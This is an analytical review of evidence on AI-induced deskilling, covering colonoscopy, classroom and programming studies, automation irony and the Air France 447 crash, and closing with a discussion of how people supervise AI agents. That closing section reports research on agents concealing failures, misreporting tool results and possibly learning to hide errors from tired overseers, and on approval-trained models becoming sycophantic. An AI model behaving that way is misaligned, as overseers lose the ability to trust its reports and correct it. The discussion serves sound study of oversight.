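For θₐ = 0.5, Δ = 2 and β = 1, that is about 0.17. If she learned from the output as strongly as she forgot, she would settle at half the system's skill. Studying the output therefore reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, unless her skill doesn't decay at all. In the model, it can also harm someone who is already better than the AI by pulling her skill down towards the AI's.

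In another variant, the AI does better work when its user is more skilled, as when an experienced writer gives clearer instructions and revises the draft. This shrinks the AI's advantage over the user, so the user has less reason to delegate. If the quality of the output depended entirely on the user, there would be no loop. The remaining variants change how the model penalises errors or split skill into two parts, and they still produce the same two outcomes.

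These checks are not fully independent, because they all assume that delegation follows short-term results and that skills decay when people delegate. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents one of the models that relax some of these assumptions. In it, people choose how much effort to put into a task. More AI help can reduce effort, which slows learning and can leave people less productive in the long run than they would be with less help. Most of the paper's findings also hold for people who plan ahead, so the danger may not depend on people being completely short-sighted.

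Short-sighted employers can produce the same pattern. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes Caosun and Aral's "augmentation trap", in which AI leaves a worker worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without it. This happens when whoever decides how to use the AI plans over a shorter period than the worker's career, or when the firm ignores what her skill is worth to her. Output rises at first whether or not the firm has fallen into the trap, so output figures can't be used to detect it.

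*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) shows that skill loss doesn't always produce two end states. In the model, AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because everyone's work becomes alike. If this effect is stronger than the effect of skill loss, people stop adopting AI en masse, and the population can settle into a stable mixture of users and non-users. This might protect novelists or designers, but it would hardly help radiologists, because the reading of a scan isn't valued for its originality.

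Huang and Vishnoi's model also leaves out people's choice of which tasks to delegate. The trainee in the model hands over scans at random, but a real trainee might give the system the routine scans and keep the difficult ones, which could teach her more per scan. She might then settle at delegating a moderate share of her scans, although the main model has no such stable state. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that delegation may build expertise in supervising AI even as it reduces practice at the task itself. Huang and Vishnoi's two-skill variant doesn't cover this possibility, because delegation erodes both skills in it.

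The model also assumes that people can soon compare their own results with the AI's. A student whose homework is marked every week can do that, but a radiologist often can't, because missed tumours come to light late. The radiologist's decision to delegate might then depend more on workload, habit or the hospital's rules than on results. These could lead her to delegate more or less, and the model's two end states might not appear at all.

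### Evidence for the loop, and what could refute it

Some evidence supports the assumption that skills decay without practice. Frigerio and colleagues cite research implying that cognitive skills lose half their strength after weeks to months of disuse. But using a tool doesn't always mean a skill goes unused. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' point that calculators leave the user to choose the calculation. Users have much less left to practise when an AI returns a finished report.

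Evidence for the whole loop is weaker. Subramanya and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers twice for *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026). They found that heavier use of generative AI was associated with greater dependence, and that greater dependence was associated with a stronger sense of having lost skills. The loop would produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if people who already felt unskilled turned to AI more. The survey asked about perceived skill loss and did not test anyone's ability.

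Experiments such as *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) do test ability, but Frigerio and colleagues caution that existing experiments mostly cover short periods and don't establish lasting losses. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model broad reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge. They likewise call irreversible decline caused by AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

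To test their model, Huang and Vishnoi propose following people over many rounds of similar tasks and recording which tasks they delegate and how good the results are. Researchers could then estimate each person's skill, the AI's skill, the decay rate and the adjustment speed, and use these to calculate where the boundary lies. Huang and Vishnoi have so far done this only with invented data. In their example, a learner's skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60 over four rounds while the share she delegates rises from 20% to 38%. With an AI skill of 0.8, the method places her on the low-skill side from the first round, when she was still fairly good at the task and did most of it herself.

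Her skill is the hardest quantity to measure. If she keeps only the easy tasks, her unaided results will overstate her skill, and if she delegates everything, she has no unaided results. Researchers would need to give her randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose similar "AI-off" assessments at regular intervals. They measure drift as the change in unaided performance divided by the time between two tests, so a negative value means that skill is declining. They have tried this only in a simulation.

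Huang and Vishnoi's model makes three predictions that such data could contradict:

- People above the estimated boundary should delegate more and lose skill, while those below it should delegate less and keep improving. The model would be in trouble if a person's side of the boundary had no relation to her later unaided performance.
- Near the boundary, small changes in early reliance should sometimes reverse the outcome. Delaying access to AI or requiring some independent practice should move some people from the low-skill path to the high-skill one. It would count against the model if early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally skilled.
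- When the AI improves, the boundary should move towards lower delegation, so that people who would have kept their skills with the older system lose them with the newer one.

A decline in skill among heavy users wouldn't confirm the model, because delegating a fixed share of work would also cause one. Researchers would have to find people who started out similar and then diverged. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to such a study, since it follows learners through years of practice in which they could delegate to AI, then measures how they perform without it. Over several years the AI would also improve, which would make the boundary harder to estimate but could also let researchers test the third prediction.

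## What happens to people's skills when the AI is taken away?

To test this, researchers let people work with an AI system, take it away and measure how well they do alone. They compare the results with the same people's earlier work, or with the work of others who never had the system. A lower score can mean that people lost the skill (deskilling), never acquired it, or still have it but give up on hard problems sooner. News reports often treat a lower score as proof of deskilling.

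### Experienced doctors working without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks.

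Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The system was then switched on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

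The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be much smaller or larger than six points.

Because the study was observational, anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists longer-term trends, the season and a different mix of patients as possible causes. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more often men, which raises it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not test workload. Their analysis includes 795 examinations from the first period and 1,382 from the second, 734 of them with AI. If the doctors were that much busier, the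 workload rather than AI may have made them look less carefully.

Some of the other results fit poorly with a general loss of skill. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). They found cancer in six patients before and eight after, though such findings are too rare for the study to detect a modest change. In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers called the fall a "genuine change in behavior" and said it was larger in centres with higher starting rates. That pattern is weak evidence of such a change, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one period will tend to have a lower one in the next by chance.

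If AI caused the fall, it more likely changed these doctors' attention than made them forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma, especially as they kept examining patients without AI throughout. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. They suggest that doctors wait for the system's marks instead of searching systematically.

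van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter in the same exchange, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the searching to AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. This could be a good trade while the AI is running, but the detection rate can't show whether the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń and two colleagues wrote in their reply that the study was meant to generate hypotheses, and asked for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

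If the fall in doctors' detection rates without AI is genuine, trials of the AI itself may overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. They point out that using AI on some patients may have made the doctors less careful with the comparison group. A six-point fall in detection in that group would account for most of the apparent benefit.

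A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate.

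This is better evidence than the Polish study in some respects, because the researchers planned the phases in advance and every doctor went through all of them. But it had no comparison group that never used AI, so the trainees' ordinary progress over about two years could have hidden a loss of skill. Three trainees did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. And since AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, they may never have relied on it much.

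### Students and programmers who didn't learn the skill

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned learners to work with or without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students. One group practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked like standard ChatGPT. A second group used the same model, but with instructions to tutor them by giving hints rather than answers. A third group practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam on the topic without AI.

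During practice, students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI. The tutor group did about as well as those students, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

The tutor therefore prevented most of the harm but didn't produce the extra learning you would have expected from its practice scores. A teacher who saw only those scores would have thought both AI groups were far ahead. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned.

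Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower exam scores to students using the open chatbot as a "crutch". The comparison with the tutor supports this but doesn't isolate the cause, because the tutor's instructions also contained the correct solutions. The open chatbot had to generate its own solutions and often got them wrong. The tutor's advantage may have come partly from better information and partly from making students do more of the work.

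The students were learning new material and had no established skill to lose, so the experiment is not evidence of deskilling. FutureEd describes a later working paper with similar findings, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), which studied mathematics students and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Adults learning at work can miss out in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

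The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The two groups differed most on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think that working through those errors taught people how Trio behaves. If so, the assistant reduced learning partly by helping people avoid errors.

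Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
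| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts scored far higher than those who delegated everything, and took less than three minutes longer. But the groups were tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, and programmers who already understood the subject better may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

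In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software developer Sean Goedecke questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people slower and dumber, as many readers assumed. The data on speed don't support that. People who pasted in the assistant's code finished fastest, while those who retyped it by hand took about as long as people without AI and learned no more than those who pasted. Some participants also spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

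The finding about learning is firmer, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But the study covered only one library, with about an hour of work and a quiz right afterwards. Participants received a flat fee and had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because in a pilot with 20 people the gap in quiz scores, relative to their spread, was more than twice as large as in the main study.

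### Giving up sooner

Grace Liu and colleagues ran three experiments for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, an April 2026 preprint. They randomly assigned online participants to solve problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. For the fraction problems, the assistant already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

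| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but in the AI group even someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers. This rule and the attention checks together removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more people with weak fraction skills probably remained in the AI group.

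In the second experiment, everyone took a test before the AI was available, and the results were used to decide whom to exclude. The difference in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that AI lowers persistence therefore comes mainly from the flawed first experiment and the small reading experiment, while all three experiments provided evidence of worse unaided performance.

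The two outcomes overlap because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the others. This suggests that roughly a third of the gap in problems solved came from skipping. The rest probably reflects missed practice rather than lost skill, since people don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. People without AI had just worked through 11 similar problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, and one of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem.

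In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users how they had used it. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who wanted hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. These groups had done similarly well on the first test. But people chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are not. Those who had the assistant but reported never using it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the comparison group, although neither group had AI help. They were most likely more capable or more motivated to begin with, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

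Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people gave up. One is that when an assistant finishes a task in seconds, people's sense of how long it should take changes, so working alone feels harder than before. The other is that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed at losing the assistant. In the last two experiments, the comparison group also had help taken away, a panel of worked examples or reading tips, but that was a much smaller loss than an assistant that would answer anything.

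The experiments also had low stakes. Participants were paid the same amount whatever they did, so they had little reason to persist with a fraction problem, whereas a radiologist whose AI fails has a patient waiting. The experiments can't show whether AI would reduce persistence when giving up has consequences.

### People who kept what they learned with AI

In some settings, people seem to learn from AI and keep the benefit without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and inexperienced or less skilled agents gained most. When software outages cut off the suggestions, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they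 had before it was introduced. The improvement was larger among those who had followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests that following AI doesn't always prevent learning.

The outages were an unplanned removal test in a real job, but they were too brief to show how agents would do after months without the assistant. The job also made it unusually easy to learn from the AI. Agents read each suggestion, decided whether to send it and saw how the customer responded. The system had learned from conversations by the company's own agents, so it could pass on the best agents' methods to newcomers.

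Mathematics students can learn from AI-written help too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though it didn't differ significantly from the group with human help. Participants received prepared help inside a tutoring program and couldn't hand their work over to a chatbot, so the result is compatible with students learning less when they use an open chatbot for answers.

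Training with AI may also benefit doctors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to those who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors later scored better on quality measures in their own colonoscopies. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so the talent of one or two of them could account for much of the result.

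In other studies, people lost the benefit of AI when it was taken away but were no worse off than before. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues, in which people wrote better posts, emails and performance reviews with AI but did not keep the improvement when they later worked alone. They also cite Wiles and colleagues, who gave AI to consultants without technical training for data science tasks. The consultants could do more with the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an "exoskeleton", but lost the extra ability without it. Losing such a benefit is different from losing a skill one already had, but a company would still depend on AI if it had assigned its consultants work they could do only with the tool.

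These results differ partly because the AI left people with different amounts to do. The support agents still handled every conversation, while a student who copies an answer may do nothing else. This explanation fits the variant of Huang and Vishnoi's model in which people learn from the AI's output, but nobody has tested it by giving workers in the same job different kinds of AI and then taking them away.

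### Surveys and brain recordings

Two widely reported studies are weaker evidence about skill because neither reliably measured what people could do after using AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported putting less critical thought into the task, while those who were more confident in themselves reported putting in more.

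The survey is useful evidence of how people say they work with AI, but it can't show that AI weakened their thinking. Respondents may have relied on AI for easy tasks, which need less thought anyway, and people are poor judges of their own mental effort. Liu and colleagues place the survey among the largely correlational studies that their own experiments were meant to improve on.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) has a stronger design in one respect, because the researchers assigned its 54 participants to groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with neither, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and many of them had trouble quoting from essays they had just finished.

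Reduced brain activity during an easier task isn't evidence of damage. A person riding a bus uses her leg muscles less than a person walking, but she can still walk when she gets off. The difficulty with quoting is more informative, although it concerns memory of one essay and not the ability to write another. In a fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, which was the closest the study came to a removal test. Only 18 participants returned, and only some of them had previously used ChatGPT, so the study provides very little evidence about lasting effects on writing.

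Both studies are therefore weaker evidence than the randomised experiments and the Polish colonoscopy study. The colonoscopy study also lacked random assignment, but it did count what doctors found when they worked without AI.

### Whether practice restores the skill

Very little is known about skill recovery. None of these studies found a loss after AI use and then followed the same people while they practised without it. The closest evidence comes from comparing Pedersen and colleagues' results with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after people stop using AI.

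That would fit the idea that the Polish doctors had changed their habits of attention, which they could probably correct sooner than they could regain a lost skill. But the two studies used different AI systems, measures and doctors, and the Norwegian doctors may never have experienced a loss. A direct test would measure the same doctors before AI, during its use, and several times after its removal. If their detection rates fell and then recovered, the researchers could also see how many examinations the recovery took.

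Recovery would probably differ across the three outcomes. People usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, so deskilling should be quicker to reverse than a failure to acquire skill. People who give up sooner may need no teaching if a few successes without AI restore their patience. Liu and colleagues tested participants only once, right after removing the AI, so the effect might not have lasted until the next day. They report that an experiment by Barcaui (2025) found lasting deficits in undergraduates after coursework with AI, which suggests that missed learning doesn't correct itself.

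### Years of use and more capable systems

The randomized experiments lasted from about 15 minutes to the length of a school course, but the main fear about dependence concerns whole working lives. The results can't simply be scaled up, because a small loss could accumulate with daily use, or people could notice it and adjust. The longest study mentioned by Pedersen and colleagues covered three years of colonoscopies, and doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. But those doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have concealed some loss.

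A randomised trial over many years may never be possible, because people in the comparison group would have to avoid AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25% to 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the sessions lasted only about an hour. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. As AI becomes a normal part of schools and hospitals, it will also become harder to find anyone who trained without it. An organisation that doesn't test its staff's unaided skills before introducing an AI system can't recover that baseline later, so it may never know what they have lost.

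The effects of more capable AI could be larger or smaller. The polyp detectors only marked spots on a screen, while the doctor still steered the camera and removed the growths. The chat assistants responded only when someone asked a question. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because users do even less when working with agents. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't include agents.

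A more capable system could also be a better teacher. Bastani and colleagues built the open chatbot and the tutor on the same model, and only the open chatbot clearly harmed learning. How much people learn from a system therefore depends on how much of the thinking it leaves to them, as well as on how capable it is. An AGI might detect that a trainee has stopped thinking and give her the next scan to read alone, if her employer wanted it to.

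With AGI, people might also work unaided far less often. The Polish doctors kept examining patients without AI on some days, and the support agents were still answering customers when the suggestions stopped. None of these studies measured people who had stopped doing the work altogether, which is the situation the argument about AGI mostly concerns.

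## Can people still supervise systems they depend on?

A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans may keep a radiologist to supervise it. She no longer reads most scans, but the hospital expects her to notice when the system goes wrong and take over. When researchers remove an AI during an experiment, participants know it is gone, but a supervisor must first discover the problem, often while the system appears to be working normally.

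### Why automation can make the operator's job harder

Engineers encountered this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits long before modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the best-known account of it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what people might expect. Designers may automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, yet leave those operators with a harder job and less preparation for it. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

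1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operators the rest. The operators mostly watch the system and take over when something abnormal happens.
2. Operators lose their touch. A practised operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one swings back and forth around the target. After a long period of watching, a once experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner.
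3. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often. New operators may never learn it, since this knowledge develops only through practice and feedback. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.
4. Operators lack an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly has no time for that.
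5. A takeover usually happens because something is already wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation.

Operators can't make up for this just by watching closely. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour when very little happened there. An automatic alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

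Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because reliable automation gives operators so little practice. Researchers now use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty people have taking over when they have lost skill, awareness of the situation, or both.

Bainbridge's paper was an argument supported by earlier studies. It didn't measure how much skill operators lose or how many accidents result.

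### The crash of Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the last minutes from flight recorders that searchers found on the seabed almost two years later:

- At about 2:02, the captain left the cockpit to rest. Two copilots remained.
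- At 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.
- Over the next seconds, the copilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.
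- At 2:10:51, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and the one at the controls kept raising the nose.
- At about 2:11:42, the captain returned. The aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute.
- At 2:14:28, it hit the sea.

All the speed displays had recovered from the original fault within about a minute. The crew needed to hold the aircraft's angle and engine power steady until then.

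Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The autopilot had flown the quiet part of the journey and handed over when conditions became abnormal. In the previous six months, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings. Neither copilot had trained in flight, at high altitude, to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable speed readings. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they expected the warning. The copilots therefore lacked these skills more because they had never learned them than because automation had eroded them.

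The captain had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience, but he had missed the events that led to the stall. The BEA judged that this made it very difficult for him to diagnose the problem. He missed them because he was resting, but anyone who has to step in during a fast-moving failure can face the same difficulty.

Lack of practice was only one cause. No message on the cockpit screens identified the faulty speed readings, and the copilots coordinated poorly. The investigators, quoted by FlightGlobal, said "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection" can explain the excessive control movements.

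The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the readings as invalid below that speed. When the copilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

These copilots disregarded the warning, and BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also tended to consider it false. But one crash can't show whether automation makes flying more dangerous overall, because investigators study flights on which pilots failed to take over, and there is no comparable record of the accidents that autopilots prevented.

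### Which flying skills fade

Measurements of pilots suggest that some skills last much better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues studied how prolonged use of automation affects manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. They measured the share of tasks on which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

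The pilots' ability to scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand had held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). With all the automation off, they had to remember where they were and work out where they should be going. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work" and that the problems his team saw with it were worrying.

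The study is small, and it compares what pilots with more and less automation find hard now, so it can't show how good they used to be. Navigating without a map is also harder in itself, so more errors don't prove that a skill has faded. But research from the 1970s found a similar pattern in pilots returning after a break. They mostly kept their hand-flying skills, but their memory for procedures and sense of position deteriorated within months.

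If the same pattern holds for AI, the people who supervise it are in a worse position than pilots. A radiologist who supervises an AI system, or a lawyer who checks contracts it drafted, depends almost entirely on the kind of skills that seem to fade faster.

### Supervising AI agents

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper. Laws and company guidelines often call for a "human in the loop", a person who checks what an AI system does and can stop it. The European Union's AI Act also calls for these people to stay alert to their own automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it.

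One reason is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because an agent asks so often. Suppose an agent that schedules a hospital's operating theatres makes 200 requests a day, and each takes three minutes to check carefully. Checking them all would take ten hours. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time, so her record will give her little reason to slow down.

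Approval fatigue is plausible, but the direct evidence from AI agents is thin. The paper's sources include a web post by Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, and an anonymous website about coding. Its evidence from older automation includes a study of boredom and distraction among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

An overseer who wants to look more closely has too much to read, because an agent can produce plans, a running account of its reasoning, requests to outside tools and the finished work faster than a person can follow. If several agents work together, she may also have to find out which one failed to pass on information. The agents' own accounts may be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI models' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

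People therefore take shortcuts. In a study Passi co-wrote, some experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became mentally distant from the code they had to review and struggled to find and fix even simple problems. This is the paper's most direct evidence of the out-of-the-loop problem with AI agents, but it covers only how developers work now, so it can't show that they used to supervise better.

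The paper relies on studies of other uses of AI as evidence of lasting damage to people's abilities. These include the Polish colonoscopy study and the brain recordings of essay writers, but none of those doctors or writers were supervising an agent. The evidence is better for inattention than for a lasting loss of ability caused by supervision. The difference matters because a break can relieve an overseer's fatigue but won't restore a skill she no longer practises.

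### How careless approvals could affect training

Careless supervision could also change the AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" feedback loop:

1. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, especially if they sound fluent.
2. The developer treats her approvals as evidence of success and uses them to train the agent.
3. Training favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries, oversimplified plans and fewer interruptions.
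4. Overseers find the new version harder to question, and approve its plans with even less thought.

This could happen without the developer intending it, whenever approval differs from what the developer really wants, which is correct action that someone has properly checked.

Evidence supports some links in the loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which validate users more often than other people would. In a study of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, people gave favourable ratings to conversations in which their beliefs, values or actions had become less in line with reality. These findings make it plausible that training on approval could reward the wrong behaviour.

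The link between overseers' fatigue and an agent's later behaviour is still conjecture, and the paper cites no measurement of it. The loop would also be weaker if developers trained agents on something other than approval, such as whether a program passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues worry that the shift from human feedback to AI feedback in training will cost people a way to correct AI. But this shift would also reduce tired overseers' influence on training, which weakens the case for the loop.

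They also raise the possibility that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect and adjust its plans, explanations or timing to hide them. Agents have concealed failures in experiments, but adapting to what a particular overseer tends to miss would take further abilities.

### Will people adapt, or will better technology solve it?

People may get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow the plan as the agent carries it out. This difference is real, but their other evidence is weaker. They cite overseers' complaints about failing attention, which early users would have even if they later adapted, and the brain recordings, which did not measure supervision.

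Their other reply is that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. This depends on whether newer agents are harder to supervise, and the paper cites one study in which improving models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what tools had returned. Aviation provides better evidence against relying on people to adapt. Pilots had flown with autopilots for decades before flight 447 crashed in 2009, but that experience did not prepare its crew. The BEA later issued 41 safety recommendations, including changes to training and cockpit design.

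Tools that give clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did might make supervision easier. Mitchell and colleagues agree that such tools are necessary and propose some. But they argue that explanations depend on the same abilities that using AI may weaken, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Better tools also can't relieve an overseer's fatigue or replace knowledge she lacks.

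In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger. One example is the flight director on Flight 447, a pair of bars on the main display that show pilots how to steer. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and at some points they indicated that the pilots should raise the nose. BEA thought the bars might have convinced the crew that their actions were appropriate.

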